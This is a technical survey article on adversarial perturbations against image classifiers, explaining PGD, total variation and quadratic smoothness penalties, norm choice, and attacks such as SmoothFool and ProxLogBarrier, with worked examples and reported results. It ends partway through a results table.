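# Total variation penalties in adversarial examples and the non-robust feature account

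## What are adversarial perturbations, total variation and image frequency?

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. People usually see no difference between the changed image and the original. Lowd and Meek showed early on that such inputs exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues worked out how to compute them with gradients. Szegedy's group also showed that they fool deep neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts this history in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

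The change an attack makes to an image often looks like faint noise. Some attackers penalise roughness so that the change varies gently across the image. Total variation, a quantity borrowed from image denoising, is one measure of roughness. The penalty's effect on an attack is relevant to a larger dispute about why models are vulnerable. One explanation is non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a tiny change can reverse.

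### The classifier and its input gradient

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each possible label. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, which some researchers scale to between 0 and 1 and others leave on the 0 to 255 scale of image files. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, written $\theta$, to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label $y$ for the input $x$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent and about 4.6 when it gives it 1 per cent.

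Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$. An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image. This input gradient holds one number per pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, then to a first approximation the loss rises most when every value changes by the full $\varepsilon$, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Each change raises the loss very little, but the effects of all 150,528 changes add up.

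No term in that calculation links a pixel to its neighbours. Whatever spatial order the resulting pattern has must come from the gradient itself.

### The perturbation and its budget

The adversarial perturbation is the small change $\delta$, and the model receives $x + \delta$ in place of $x$. The attacker keeps $\delta$ within a norm budget, a limit $\varepsilon$ on its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the general formula for the norms in common use:

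$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, the $\ell_p$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates, and the limit, $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any one pixel value. The $\ell_0$ measure counts the altered pixels.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, which Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) note is harder to achieve reliably in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds, so rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable. Definitions also differ slightly between papers. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) count every prediction that the attack changed, so a change from a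 wrong label to the right one would count as a success.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward projected gradient descent (PGD) as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The name is slightly misleading, since an untargeted attack climbs the loss (it descends the negative loss). From a random starting point inside the budget, the attacker does the following:

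1. Compute the input gradient at the current image and take a small step of size $\alpha$ along it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the step uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel value moves up or down by $\alpha$.
2. Project back into the budget. For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each pixel's total change to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$; for $\ell_2$ it means shrinking $\delta$ until its length is $\varepsilon$, if it has grown longer.
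3. Repeat from the new image for a fixed number of steps.

In symbols, with $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

A targeted attack instead steps in the direction that lowers the loss for the label the attacker wants. The older fast gradient sign method is the special case with a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

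On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3 per cent of the range, and seven steps of size 2. Seven steps could move a pixel value 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. A value whose gradient keeps its sign throughout will usually end up changed by exactly $+8$ or $-8$.

For each of several images, they also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the image. The final losses clustered tightly, but pairs of the separate maxima they measured were about as far apart as random points in the budget, at angles close to 90 degrees. So one image has many different perturbations that work about equally well, and which one plain PGD finds depends on its random starting point. This seems to leave some room for an attacker who prefers a smooth perturbation, although the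 experiment doesn't show whether any of them are smooth.

### Transfer and adversarial training

PGD needs the model's gradients, which an outsider usually can't access. Instead, they can train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on that model and apply it to the target. If the perturbation still works, it is said to transfer.

A standard model is one that its makers trained on ordinary data with no defence in mind. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary training images with perturbed ones, under their correct labels, and computes fresh perturbations as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a contest between two optimisers:

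$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which they approximated with PGD, and the outer minimum is training. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2 per cent on ordinary images after standard training and 87.3 per cent after adversarial training. Seven-step PGD computed on the adversarially trained network cut its accuracy to 50.0 per cent. Perturbations computed on an independently trained copy cut it to 64.2 per cent, and those computed on a standard model only to 86.0 per cent. These results date from 2017, and their pattern matters more here than the exact accuracies. In 2025 NIST still listed adversarial training among three classes of defence that have held up, and it noted the same drawback, lower accuracy on clean data, along with the heavy computation needed to generate the perturbations.

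### Low and high frequency

If an image 224 pixels wide consists of alternating dark and light vertical stripes, each 56 pixels wide, it holds two full cycles of dark and light, which is a low frequency. If each stripe is one pixel wide, the image holds 112 cycles, the most the pixel grid can represent. A uniform grey image has frequency zero.

A Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of striped waves at every available frequency and orientation. These waves are like the stripes above, but they rise and fall gradually instead of having hard edges. A cosine transform is similar but uses only cosines. A researcher can check whether a perturbation is high-frequency by transforming it and comparing its strength above and below a cut-off frequency. Another method is to delete everything on one side of the cut-off, transform back and test whether the remainder still fools the model. Researchers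 choose the cut-off themselves, so two studies with different cut-offs can describe the same perturbation differently.

An image with a dark left half and a light right half changes only once from side to side, but representing the hard edge between the halves takes high-frequency waves as well as low-frequency ones. A pattern of large flat blocks therefore has most of its strength at low frequencies, with a smaller amount extending into the high ones.

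### Total variation

Total variation (TV) measures roughness without any transform, by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Rudin, Osher and Fatemi (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, introduced it to image denoising: they removed noise from a picture by searching for the image with the least total variation that still fitted the known statistics of the noise. Getreuer (2012), in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman*, sets out the two discrete versions. Applied to a perturbation with value $\delta_{i,j}$ at position $(i,j)$, the anisotropic version is the sum of absolute neighbour differences,

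$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{aniso}}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \left( |\delta_{i+1,j} - \delta_{i,j}| + |\delta_{i,j+1} - \delta_{i,j}| \right),$$

and the isotropic version is the sum of local gradient lengths,

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{iso}}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{ (\delta_{i+1,j} - \delta_{i,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j+1} - \delta_{i,j})^2 }.$$

Differences that would reach past the border count as zero, and for a colour image the TV of the three channels can be added up. Isotropic TV, the usual version, does not change when the image is rotated, though this is exact only for continuous images. Anisotropic TV does change, because it is larger for a diagonal edge than for an edge of the same length along the grid. The square root in the isotropic formula has no derivative where the pattern is perfectly flat, so some programs add a small constant under the root.

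Guo and colleagues used the denoising idea as a defence. They kept a random half of an attacked image's pixels and rebuilt a low-TV image that fitted those pixels. They reasoned that the perturbation is mostly fine-scale variation, which TV measures.

A grid of 4 by 4 pixels shows how perturbations with the same norms can differ in TV. Suppose every pixel of the perturbation is either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, as tends to happen with PGD. The grid has 24 pairs of neighbours, 12 horizontal and 12 vertical, and the two values in a pair with opposite signs differ by $2\varepsilon$.

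In a checkerboard all 24 pairs have opposite signs, so the anisotropic TV is $24 \times 2\varepsilon = 48\varepsilon$, the maximum for any pattern within this budget. If the left half is $+\varepsilon$ and the right half $-\varepsilon$, only the four pairs that straddle the middle differ, and the TV is $8\varepsilon$. A constant shift, with every pixel at $+\varepsilon$, has a TV of 0. Vertical stripes one pixel wide fall in between, because every horizontal pair differs and no vertical pair does.

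| Pattern | $\ell_\infty$ size | $\ell_2$ size | Anisotropic TV | Isotropic TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | ε | 4ε | 48ε | about 37.5ε |
| One-pixel stripes | ε | 4ε | 24ε | 24ε |
| Left-right split | ε | 4ε | 8ε | 8ε |
| Constant shift | ε | 4ε | 0 | 0 |

Each column of norms has the same value in every row. The largest change is $\varepsilon$, and the Euclidean length is $\sqrt{16\varepsilon^2} = 4\varepsilon$. Any other $\ell_p$ norm would also be the same for every pattern, because these norms depend only on the sizes of the entries, not their positions. The checkerboard and the left-right split, for example, each have eight pluses and eight minuses, so one is a rearrangement of the other. A norm budget therefore places no constraint on smoothness beyond the ceiling of $48\varepsilon$.

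A uniform shift has zero TV however large it is, so limiting TV does not limit the size of a perturbation. TV also scales with the perturbation, so doubling every entry doubles the TV. TV is therefore a fair comparison of roughness only if the two perturbations have the same norm or each TV is divided by the perturbation's norm.

### Small, invisible and smooth

Writing on adversarial examples often fails to distinguish these three properties. Whether a perturbation is small depends on its norm, which is a poor guide to whether people can see it. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which a viewer hardly notices but which produces a large $\ell_p$ distance because nearly every pixel changes. Conversely, removing a few important edges from an image can greatly change how it looks to a viewer while producing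 only a small distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had already acknowledged that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues, who worked with $\ell_\infty$, called richer notions of similarity an important direction for later research.

Researchers have tried substitutes for the norm. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgements of similarity directly to guide the search for the perturbation. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the norm with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on the two images, using weights that Zhang and colleagues fitted to human similarity judgements. LPIPS matches viewers' judgements more closely than the norm does, but it still only approximates them.

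Finally, a smooth perturbation changes gradually from pixel to pixel, but a perturbation with low TV can still change abruptly. For example, a row of four pixels with the values $-\varepsilon, -\varepsilon, +\varepsilon, +\varepsilon$ has a TV of $2\varepsilon$, and so does a row of four that climbs evenly from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$. A penalty on squared differences would be three times as large for the first row. This is why TV denoising can keep sharp edges, and also why it tends to break a picture into large constant zones, an effect that *Discontinuities of the minimizers of the weighted or anisotropic total variation* (2014) calls staircasing. A perturbation with low TV may well look blocky for the same reason.

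A perturbation's smoothness also doesn't determine how visible it is. Brightening a whole photograph by 100 levels out of 255 adds a perturbation with a TV of zero, but anyone would notice the change with the original alongside. A checkerboard of plus and minus one level has the highest TV possible for changes of that size, but almost certainly nobody would see it on an ordinary screen.

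## How is a smoothness penalty added to an attack?

Plain PGD changes each pixel value according to that value's own gradient. To get a smooth perturbation, the attacker adds a term that grows with roughness and minimises the sum:

$$\min_\delta \; L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta) + c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$$

The first term, the adversarial loss, is low when the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, it can be the cross-entropy for the target label. For untargeted attacks, *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) uses a margin loss from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. This loss is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, plus a margin, with negative results counted as zero. It reaches zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by the margin, and from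 then on only the other two terms shape the perturbation. Negative cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in its mistake, so the attacker may accept a rougher perturbation to gain confidence that the attack doesn't need.

The second term limits the size of the perturbation. An attacker can instead project the perturbation onto a norm budget, as in PGD, but the attack needs one of the two because a uniform shift has zero TV at any size.

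The third term links each pixel to its neighbours. Under anisotropic TV, the penalty's gradient at a pixel higher than all four neighbours is $4\lambda$, regardless of the height difference. Ignoring the size term, such a peak remains only if raising it lowers the adversarial loss at a rate of more than $4\lambda$. At a pixel with two higher and two lower neighbours, the penalty's gradient is zero, so the penalty does not push any single pixel on a steady slope up or down.

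### The perturbation or the whole image

The attacker could instead penalise $\mathrm{TV}(x+\delta)$, the roughness of the finished image, which gives different results from penalising $\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 110, and the attack adds 3 to the first and subtracts 3 from the second. This pair adds 6 to the perturbation's TV, but the difference between the pixels in the finished image shrinks from 10 to 4, so the image's TV falls by 6. If the signs are reversed, the pair still adds 6 to the perturbation's TV, but the image's TV rises by 6.

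A total variation penalty on the whole image favors perturbations that flatten the photograph's contrast. In textured areas, where the differences between neighboring pixels are larger in the photograph than in the perturbation, the perturbation increases some differences and decreases others. These changes partly cancel, so fine noise adds little to the total penalty. In perfectly flat areas, the penalty equals a penalty on the perturbation $\delta$ alone. Only the penalty on $\delta$ measures the roughness of what the attacker added, and the rest of this section is about that penalty.

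Patches are a special case because a patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so its TV is also the TV of that part of the finished image. Stickers that add to the surface are an intermediate case. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) penalises $\mathrm{TV}(M\cdot\delta)$, where the mask $M$ is zero outside the sticker, so the penalty also includes the jump at the sticker's edge.

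### The missing derivative

Gradient methods need the slope of every term, but the absolute value has none at zero because its slope is $-1$ on one side and $+1$ on the other. This matters because the penalty creates flat patches, where all differences between neighbouring pixels are zero.

One remedy is to use a subgradient, which at zero can be any number between $-1$ and $+1$. Software commonly picks 0. This is valid, but descent with a fixed step then has trouble settling. If two neighbours differ by less than the step, which one is larger flips at each step, and they never become exactly equal.

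Isotropic TV needs the small constant under the root, because its derivative on a flat patch is zero divided by zero, and an attack that starts from $\delta = 0$ has this problem at every pixel on its first step. With the constant written as $\kappa^2$, each pixel's term becomes

$$\sqrt{d_h^2 + d_v^2 + \kappa^2}$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical differences. For differences much larger than $\kappa$ this is close to ordinary TV. For much smaller ones it is approximately $\kappa + (d_h^2 + d_v^2)/2\kappa$, a penalty on squared differences.

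The constant under the square root should be small because adversarial perturbations are small. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 8 levels out of 255, the perturbation can differ by at most 0.063 between neighbouring pixels. A constant of 0.01 gives $\kappa = 0.1$, which makes the intended TV penalty close to quadratic for every perturbation inside the budget. A constant of $10^{-8}$ gives $\kappa = 0.0001$, about a fortieth of one brightness level, which is small enough for most purposes.

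### Choosing the weight

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how the TV term is scaled. On a 224×224 colour image with values between 0 and 1, the roughest perturbation within a budget of 8 levels has an anisotropic TV of about 18,800, while the classification loss is usually a single-digit number. A $\lambda$ of around 0.0001 makes the two comparable. If the program averages over the roughly 300,000 neighbour pairs instead of summing, the equivalent $\lambda$ is 300,000 times larger, so two papers that report the same $\lambda$ may have used very different amounts of smoothing.

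The simplest option is to use one fixed $\lambda$ for all images. Some attacks then fail that would have succeeded with a smaller weight, and others may end up rougher than necessary. Searching for a suitable weight for each image avoids this but requires running the attack several times per image. Zhang and colleagues describe such a search in the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the weight multiplies the size term. The attacker repeats the optimisation with different weights and keeps the successful result with the least distortion. An attacker could search over $\lambda$ in the same way and keep the smoothest successful result.

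A third option is to change the weight as the optimisation proceeds. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, train a neural network to generate ring-shaped patches that fit the border of a traffic sign. They argue that strong texture constraints at the start make it hard to reduce the attack loss, while weak ones at the end leave the patch conspicuous. Their TV weight therefore rises in a straight line over the first 600 training steps:

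$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(t) = \lambda \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{t}{600}\right)$$

A second factor, between 0 and 1, multiplies this weight. It depends on the gap between the patch's average colour and the sign's, measured in units designed to match human colour perception. The factor is above 0.999 at a gap of 10 units, one half at 12 and below 0.001 at 14. At step 300, with a gap of 12, the TV penalty therefore has a quarter of its final weight.

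The reasoning is plausible, but Ji and colleagues varied the patch's width and strength in their ablation experiments and didn't compare the schedule with a fixed weight, so it is unknown how much of their attack's performance comes from the warm-up.

The weight can also vary across the image. *Attack Anything* (2024) describes a large background pattern made of several joined patches, with a higher smoothness weight near the joins because a uniform weight had not smoothed them enough. The paper's penalty is a sum of squared differences, which is commonly called total variation but differs substantially from total variation in the strict sense.

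### A quadratic penalty is a low-pass filter

Squared differences are easier to analyse, because the best perturbation has an exact formula. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss the attacker wants to raise. Near the current image, adding $\delta$ raises that loss by about $\langle g, \delta\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. Let $D$ be the operation that takes all neighbour differences, so that $\|D\delta\|^2$ is the sum of their squares. The attacker maximises

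$$\langle g, \delta\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|D\delta\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $g - \delta - \lambda D^\top D\,\delta = 0$, and therefore

$$\delta = (I + \lambda D^\top D)^{-1} g.$$

Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the answer is the gradient itself. With it, the answer is the gradient after a linear filter, and a Fourier transform shows what kind of filter. Suppose the image wraps around, so that the right edge touches the left and the top touches the bottom. A wave that advances by an angle $\omega_h$ per pixel horizontally and $\omega_v$ vertically then passes through $D^\top D$ with its shape unchanged, multiplied by

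$$m = 4\sin^2(\omega_h/2) + 4\sin^2(\omega_v/2).$$

The filter keeps a fraction $1/(1+\lambda m)$ of that wave. For a checkerboard, both angles are 180 degrees and $m = 8$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the filter keeps one ninth of the wave. For vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, the horizontal angle is 45 degrees, $m$ is 0.586, and the filter keeps a fraction of 0.63.

| Component of the gradient | $m$ | Kept with λ = 1 | Kept with λ = 10 |
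|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wave of period 32 pixels | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Wave of period 8 pixels | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| One-pixel stripes | 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Checkerboard | 8 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A quadratic smoothness penalty is a low-pass filter on the gradient, and $\lambda$ sets how much high-frequency content it removes. *SmoothFool* (2019) defines roughness directly as the energy of the perturbation's high-frequency part, which is also a quadratic penalty.

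The formula also gives a first estimate of how much smoothness reduces the loss gain for a given step length. Suppose the gradient consists of a checkerboard and a wave of period 8, each with Euclidean length $a$. After the filter with $\lambda = 1$, their lengths are $0.11a$ and $0.63a$. The loss gain is $0.11a^2 + 0.63a^2 = 0.74a^2$, and the length of the step is $\sqrt{0.11^2 + 0.63^2}\,a = 0.64a$, so the gain per unit of length is about $1.16a$. The best possible step of the same length follows the unfiltered gradient and gains $\sqrt{2}\,a = 1.41a$ per unit, so the smooth step achieves about 82 per cent of the best possible gain.

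This is a small drop given how much the pattern has changed, with the wave now accounting for 97 per cent of the step's squared length, up from 50. The drop is small because a step can turn fairly far from the steepest direction and still climb nearly as fast. In this example, raising $\lambda$ without limit only lowers the rate of climb to 76 per cent of the maximum.

Smoothing reduces the gain more for other gradients. With $\lambda = 1$, the filter's factors lie between 1/9 and 1, so Kantorovich's inequality guarantees at least 60 per cent of the best first-order gain for any gradient. In the worst case, 90 per cent of the gradient's squared length is in the checkerboard and the rest is in a constant shift. With $\lambda = 10$, the guarantee drops to 22 per cent. The loss from smoothing therefore depends on how much of the gradient is fine-grained. These figures apply to a single small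 step. The gradient changes over many steps, and an attacker can recover some of the loss with extra iterations.

### Total variation keeps the edges

Replace the quadratic penalty with TV and the same calculation leads somewhere familiar. Maximising $\langle g,\delta\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|^2 - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$ is equivalent to

$$\min_\delta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta - g\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta),$$

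which is TV denoising, the method of Rudin and colleagues, with the gradient in the role of the noisy picture. The best step is the denoised gradient.

The fraction of a pattern that survives TV denoising depends on the pattern's strength, so no fixed filter can reproduce it. In a checkerboard of height $a$ on a wrapped image, each pixel differs from four neighbours, and anisotropic TV denoising lowers the height to $a - 4\lambda$, or to zero if $4\lambda$ is larger than $a$. The quadratic penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would leave a ninth of the height for any $a$.

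In an image whose left half is $-a$ and right half is $+a$, few pixels touch a boundary, so the height falls only to $a - 4\lambda/W$, where $W$ is the width in pixels. With $\lambda = a/4$, which is enough to remove the checkerboard, a split image 224 pixels wide loses less than half a per cent of its height, and the boundary stays perfectly sharp. The quadratic penalty blurs the boundary. With $\lambda = 1$, the jump of $2a$ shrinks to about $0.9a$, and the rest of the change spreads over the next few pixels.

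Ji and colleagues say they use absolute differences instead of squared ones because absolute differences preserve edges. These sharp edges make TV-penalised perturbations blocky and leave some high frequencies in them, so a quadratic penalty is better for an attacker who wants to remove high frequencies.

The update rule can undo some of this smoothing. An $\ell_\infty$ attack that uses only the sign of the gradient turns any smooth slope into areas of $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ with hard edges between them. These areas are larger than they would be without smoothing, but after one step the perturbation is blocky under either penalty.

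### Hard constraints and the log barrier

With a penalty, the attacker chooses the weight $\lambda$ given to roughness but doesn't directly control how rough the perturbation will be. A hard constraint sets a limit on the roughness, for example $\mathrm{TV}(\delta) \le \tau$. In a convex problem the two are interchangeable, because every limit $\tau$ corresponds to some weight $\lambda$. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so this correspondence can fail.

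Zhang and colleagues moved from one to the other for a practical reason. A pairwise penalty passes information only between nearby pixels in each iteration, and each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a pattern takes many costly iterations to become smooth across the whole image. They instead optimise a free variable $z$ and define the perturbation as the output of a smoothing filter applied to $z$. Every perturbation the attack considers is then already smooth. This is the limit of their penalised problem as the smoothness weight goes to infinity. (Their filter also adapts to the photograph, smoothing most where the photograph is smooth.)

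Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, put the hard constraint on the other side. In their attack, ProxLogBarrier, misclassification is the constraint and TV is the quantity to minimise. Let $F$ be the model's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The attack solves

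$$\min_\delta \; \mathrm{TV}(\delta) - \nu \log F(x+\delta).$$

The logarithm acts as a barrier. As the image nears the decision boundary, $F$ approaches zero, $-\log F$ grows without limit, and the search turns back. PGD starts at or near the original image and moves away from it. ProxLogBarrier starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as the original under heavy noise, and moves towards the original:

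1. Take a gradient step on the barrier term alone, which moves the image away from the decision boundary.
2. Apply the proximal operator of TV. If $z$ is the perturbation after the first step, replace it with the $\delta$ that minimises $\mathrm{TV}(\delta) + \frac{1}{2\mu}\|\delta - z\|^2$.
3. Clip the pixel values to the valid range.
4. If the model now classifies the image correctly, back up along the line to the previous image until the model is wrong again.
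5. Keep the image if it has the lowest TV so far, and reduce the barrier weight $\nu$ at regular intervals so that the search can move closer to the boundary.

The second step is TV denoising again, this time of the perturbation. The algorithm solves this small problem directly, so it doesn't need the slope of TV at zero and uses neither a subgradient nor a constant under the root. Neighbouring pixels of the perturbation can become exactly equal.

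Pooladian and colleagues ran the TV version on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). On ImageNet, they counted an attack as successful only if the correct label left the model's top five. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the median TV of the perturbations was 2.52 on MNIST, 1.36 on CIFAR-10 and 13.4 on ImageNet. For comparison, changing a single interior pixel in one colour channel from 0 to 1 gives a TV of 4. On the photographs, the perturbation was often a faint tint over the whole image, and otherwise a change confined to one or a few regions. A tint would be expected, since the objective has no size term.

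They knew of no other TV attack to compare with, so it is hard to tell how close these values are to the true minimum. The method beat its competitors on standard ImageNet models under $\ell_2$, but under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 levels it fooled the model on 33.8 per cent of images, against 98.6 per cent for PGD. The TV figures are best read as upper limits, because perturbations at least this smooth exist and a better search might find smoother ones.

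### Sparse and smooth together

Adding an $\ell_1$ term, the sum of the absolute values of $\delta$, makes a uniform tint expensive. Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, combine it with isotropic TV:

$$\min_\mu \; \|\mu\|_1 + \mathrm{TV}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to misclassification on average}$$

The $\ell_1$ term drives most values to zero and the TV term evens out the rest, so the solution tends to be a few connected patches on an unchanged background. Both terms have weight one, so there is no $\lambda$ to choose, though there is no particular reason for that ratio. The word "average" is used because $\mu$ is the mean of random Gaussian noise. Alfadly and colleagues derived formulas for a small network's average output under such noise and applied them to larger networks through a linear approximation.

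On one handwritten 3, the solution was a compact change at the upper left of the digit, where a 9 has its closed loop, and the network classified the result as a 9. On photographs of faces with seven emotion labels, targeted attacks from every label to every other label had success rates of 60 to 100 per cent, though these rates are rough because there were only ten images per label. In another test on 30 faces, around 90 per cent of the values in $\mu$ were effectively zero, and that share fell only slightly when the attack had to produce a more confident mistake. These attacks are easier than the small-perturbation attacks in most of this literature because they have no tight norm budget.

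### The norm alone changes smoothness

An attacker who adds no smoothness term still influences smoothness by choosing a norm. This may seem to contradict the 4 by 4 example, in which every pattern had the same norms. But the norm determines how the attack converts the gradient into a perturbation. For a budget with $1 < p < \infty$, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the best first-order step changes each value in proportion to

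$$\mathrm{sgn}(g_i)\,|g_i|^{1/(p-1)}.$$

Where an entry of the gradient is twice as large as its neighbour, the perturbation is twice as large with $p = 2$, 4 times as large with $p = 1.5$, and about 1,000 times as large with $p = 1.1$. As $p$ approaches 1, the perturbation shrinks to isolated spikes at the gradient's peaks, which make it rough.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured this for $p$ between 1 and 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked nine image classifiers (five convolutional networks and four transformers) on four datasets, in both standard and adversarially trained versions. For each combination of model, dataset and $p$, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to one third of its clean-image value, for example from 90 to 30 per cent. Without this control, a difference in smoothness might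 only reflect a stronger or weaker attack.

Smoothness was measured in three ways. Two measures record how much the perturbation changes when smoothed with either a Gaussian blur or a low-pass filter, at a range of strengths. The third predicts each pixel from the slopes at its neighbours and records the error. Two other measures record sparsity, meaning how concentrated the perturbation is in a few values.

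Smoothness rose with $p$ and levelled off near $p = 1.4$. Sparsity fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Duhme and colleagues concluded that the best combination of smoothness and sparsity lies between 1.3 and 1.5, not at the usual choices of 1 and 2. The best value was usually around 1.3 for convolutional networks, while for transformers it varied more and was often 1.4 to 1.5.

Duhme and colleagues' main algorithm only works for $p$ above 1, so they used a different one at exactly $p = 1$, which confounds the results at the low end of the range. Smoothness and sparsity both jump between $p = 1$ and $p = 1.01$, even though the norm barely changes. They attribute the jump to the algorithms, though their text is inconsistent about which one produces the sparser perturbations. The problem may also affect the results at other values of $p$, because they rescaled each measure to run from 0 to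 1 over the tested values before looking for the best compromise. An odd value at $p = 1$ can therefore shift the whole scale.

A more serious problem is that the smoothness measures, as defined, are not divided by the size of the perturbation. Halving every value makes a perturbation score as smoother, although its pattern is the same. An attack with $p = 2$ searches for perturbations of small Euclidean length, and one with $p$ near 1 usually needs a greater length for the same effect. Smaller perturbations could therefore explain some of the measured gain in smoothness between $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, and part of the levelling-off. Dividing each score by the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length would settle this. The study also stops at $p = 2$, so it omits the $\ell_\infty$ budget that Mądry and colleagues and many later researchers have used.

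## When does smoothing weaken an attack, and when does it strengthen it?

When the attacker knows the model completely, requiring smoothness can't improve the best possible attack. The smooth perturbations within a norm budget are a subset of all perturbations within it, so the highest loss among them can't exceed the highest loss overall.

This argument assumes that the attacker finds the best perturbation, and that it arrives unaltered at the model it was computed on. Many attacks break one of these assumptions. An attacker who sees only a model's answers can't search 150,528 dimensions thoroughly. The best perturbation for one model may be mediocre on another, and a camera may fail to record a fine printed pattern. Smoothing can strengthen the attack in each of these cases, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

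### The cost on a known model

*SmoothFool*, the 2019 attack by Dabouei and colleagues, gives a fairly direct measure of the cost, because it searches for a small perturbation of a chosen smoothness. It builds on DeepFool, an earlier attack that finds approximately the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that changes the label. It works as follows:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image $x$ to find a nearby point $x_p$ on the decision boundary.
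2. Treat the boundary around $x_p$ as flat. The direction $w$ at right angles to it is the gradient of the new label's score minus the gradient of the original label's score.
3. Blur $w$ to get a smooth direction $\tilde w$. Dabouei and colleagues mostly used a Gaussian blur, whose standard deviation $\sigma$, in pixels, sets the smoothness.
4. Move from $x$ along $\tilde w$ until the image reaches the flat approximation of the boundary.
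5. Bring any out-of-range pixel values back into the valid range.
6. If the label hasn't changed, because the real boundary is curved, repeat from the new image.

The fourth step has a formula, which also gives the cost of smoothness:

$$r = \frac{w^\top(x_p - x)}{w^\top \tilde w}\,\tilde w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{D}{\cos\theta}$$

Here $D$ is the straight-line distance to the flat boundary and $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\tilde w$. In the earlier example, where the gradient is made of a checkerboard and a wave, $\cos\theta$ is 0.82, so the smooth perturbation must be 22 per cent longer to reach the same boundary. As the gradient becomes more fine-grained, $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees and the required length grows without limit.

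In the fifth step, *SmoothFool* marks the out-of-range pixels, blurs that mask with the same filter, and subtracts a multiple of the blurred mask until every value is valid. The perturbation therefore shrinks around each out-of-range pixel as well as at it. Ordinary clipping cuts each pixel separately, which adds the photograph's edges to a smooth perturbation.

| Dataset | Largest blur with 100% success | Largest blur with 20% success | Perturbation length relative to DeepFool, at σ = 2 |
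|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.1 pixels | 7.8 pixels | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4 pixels | 124.4 pixels | 7.6 to 8.4 times |
| ImageNet | 19.3 pixels | 165.3 pixels | 1.1 to 2.3 times |

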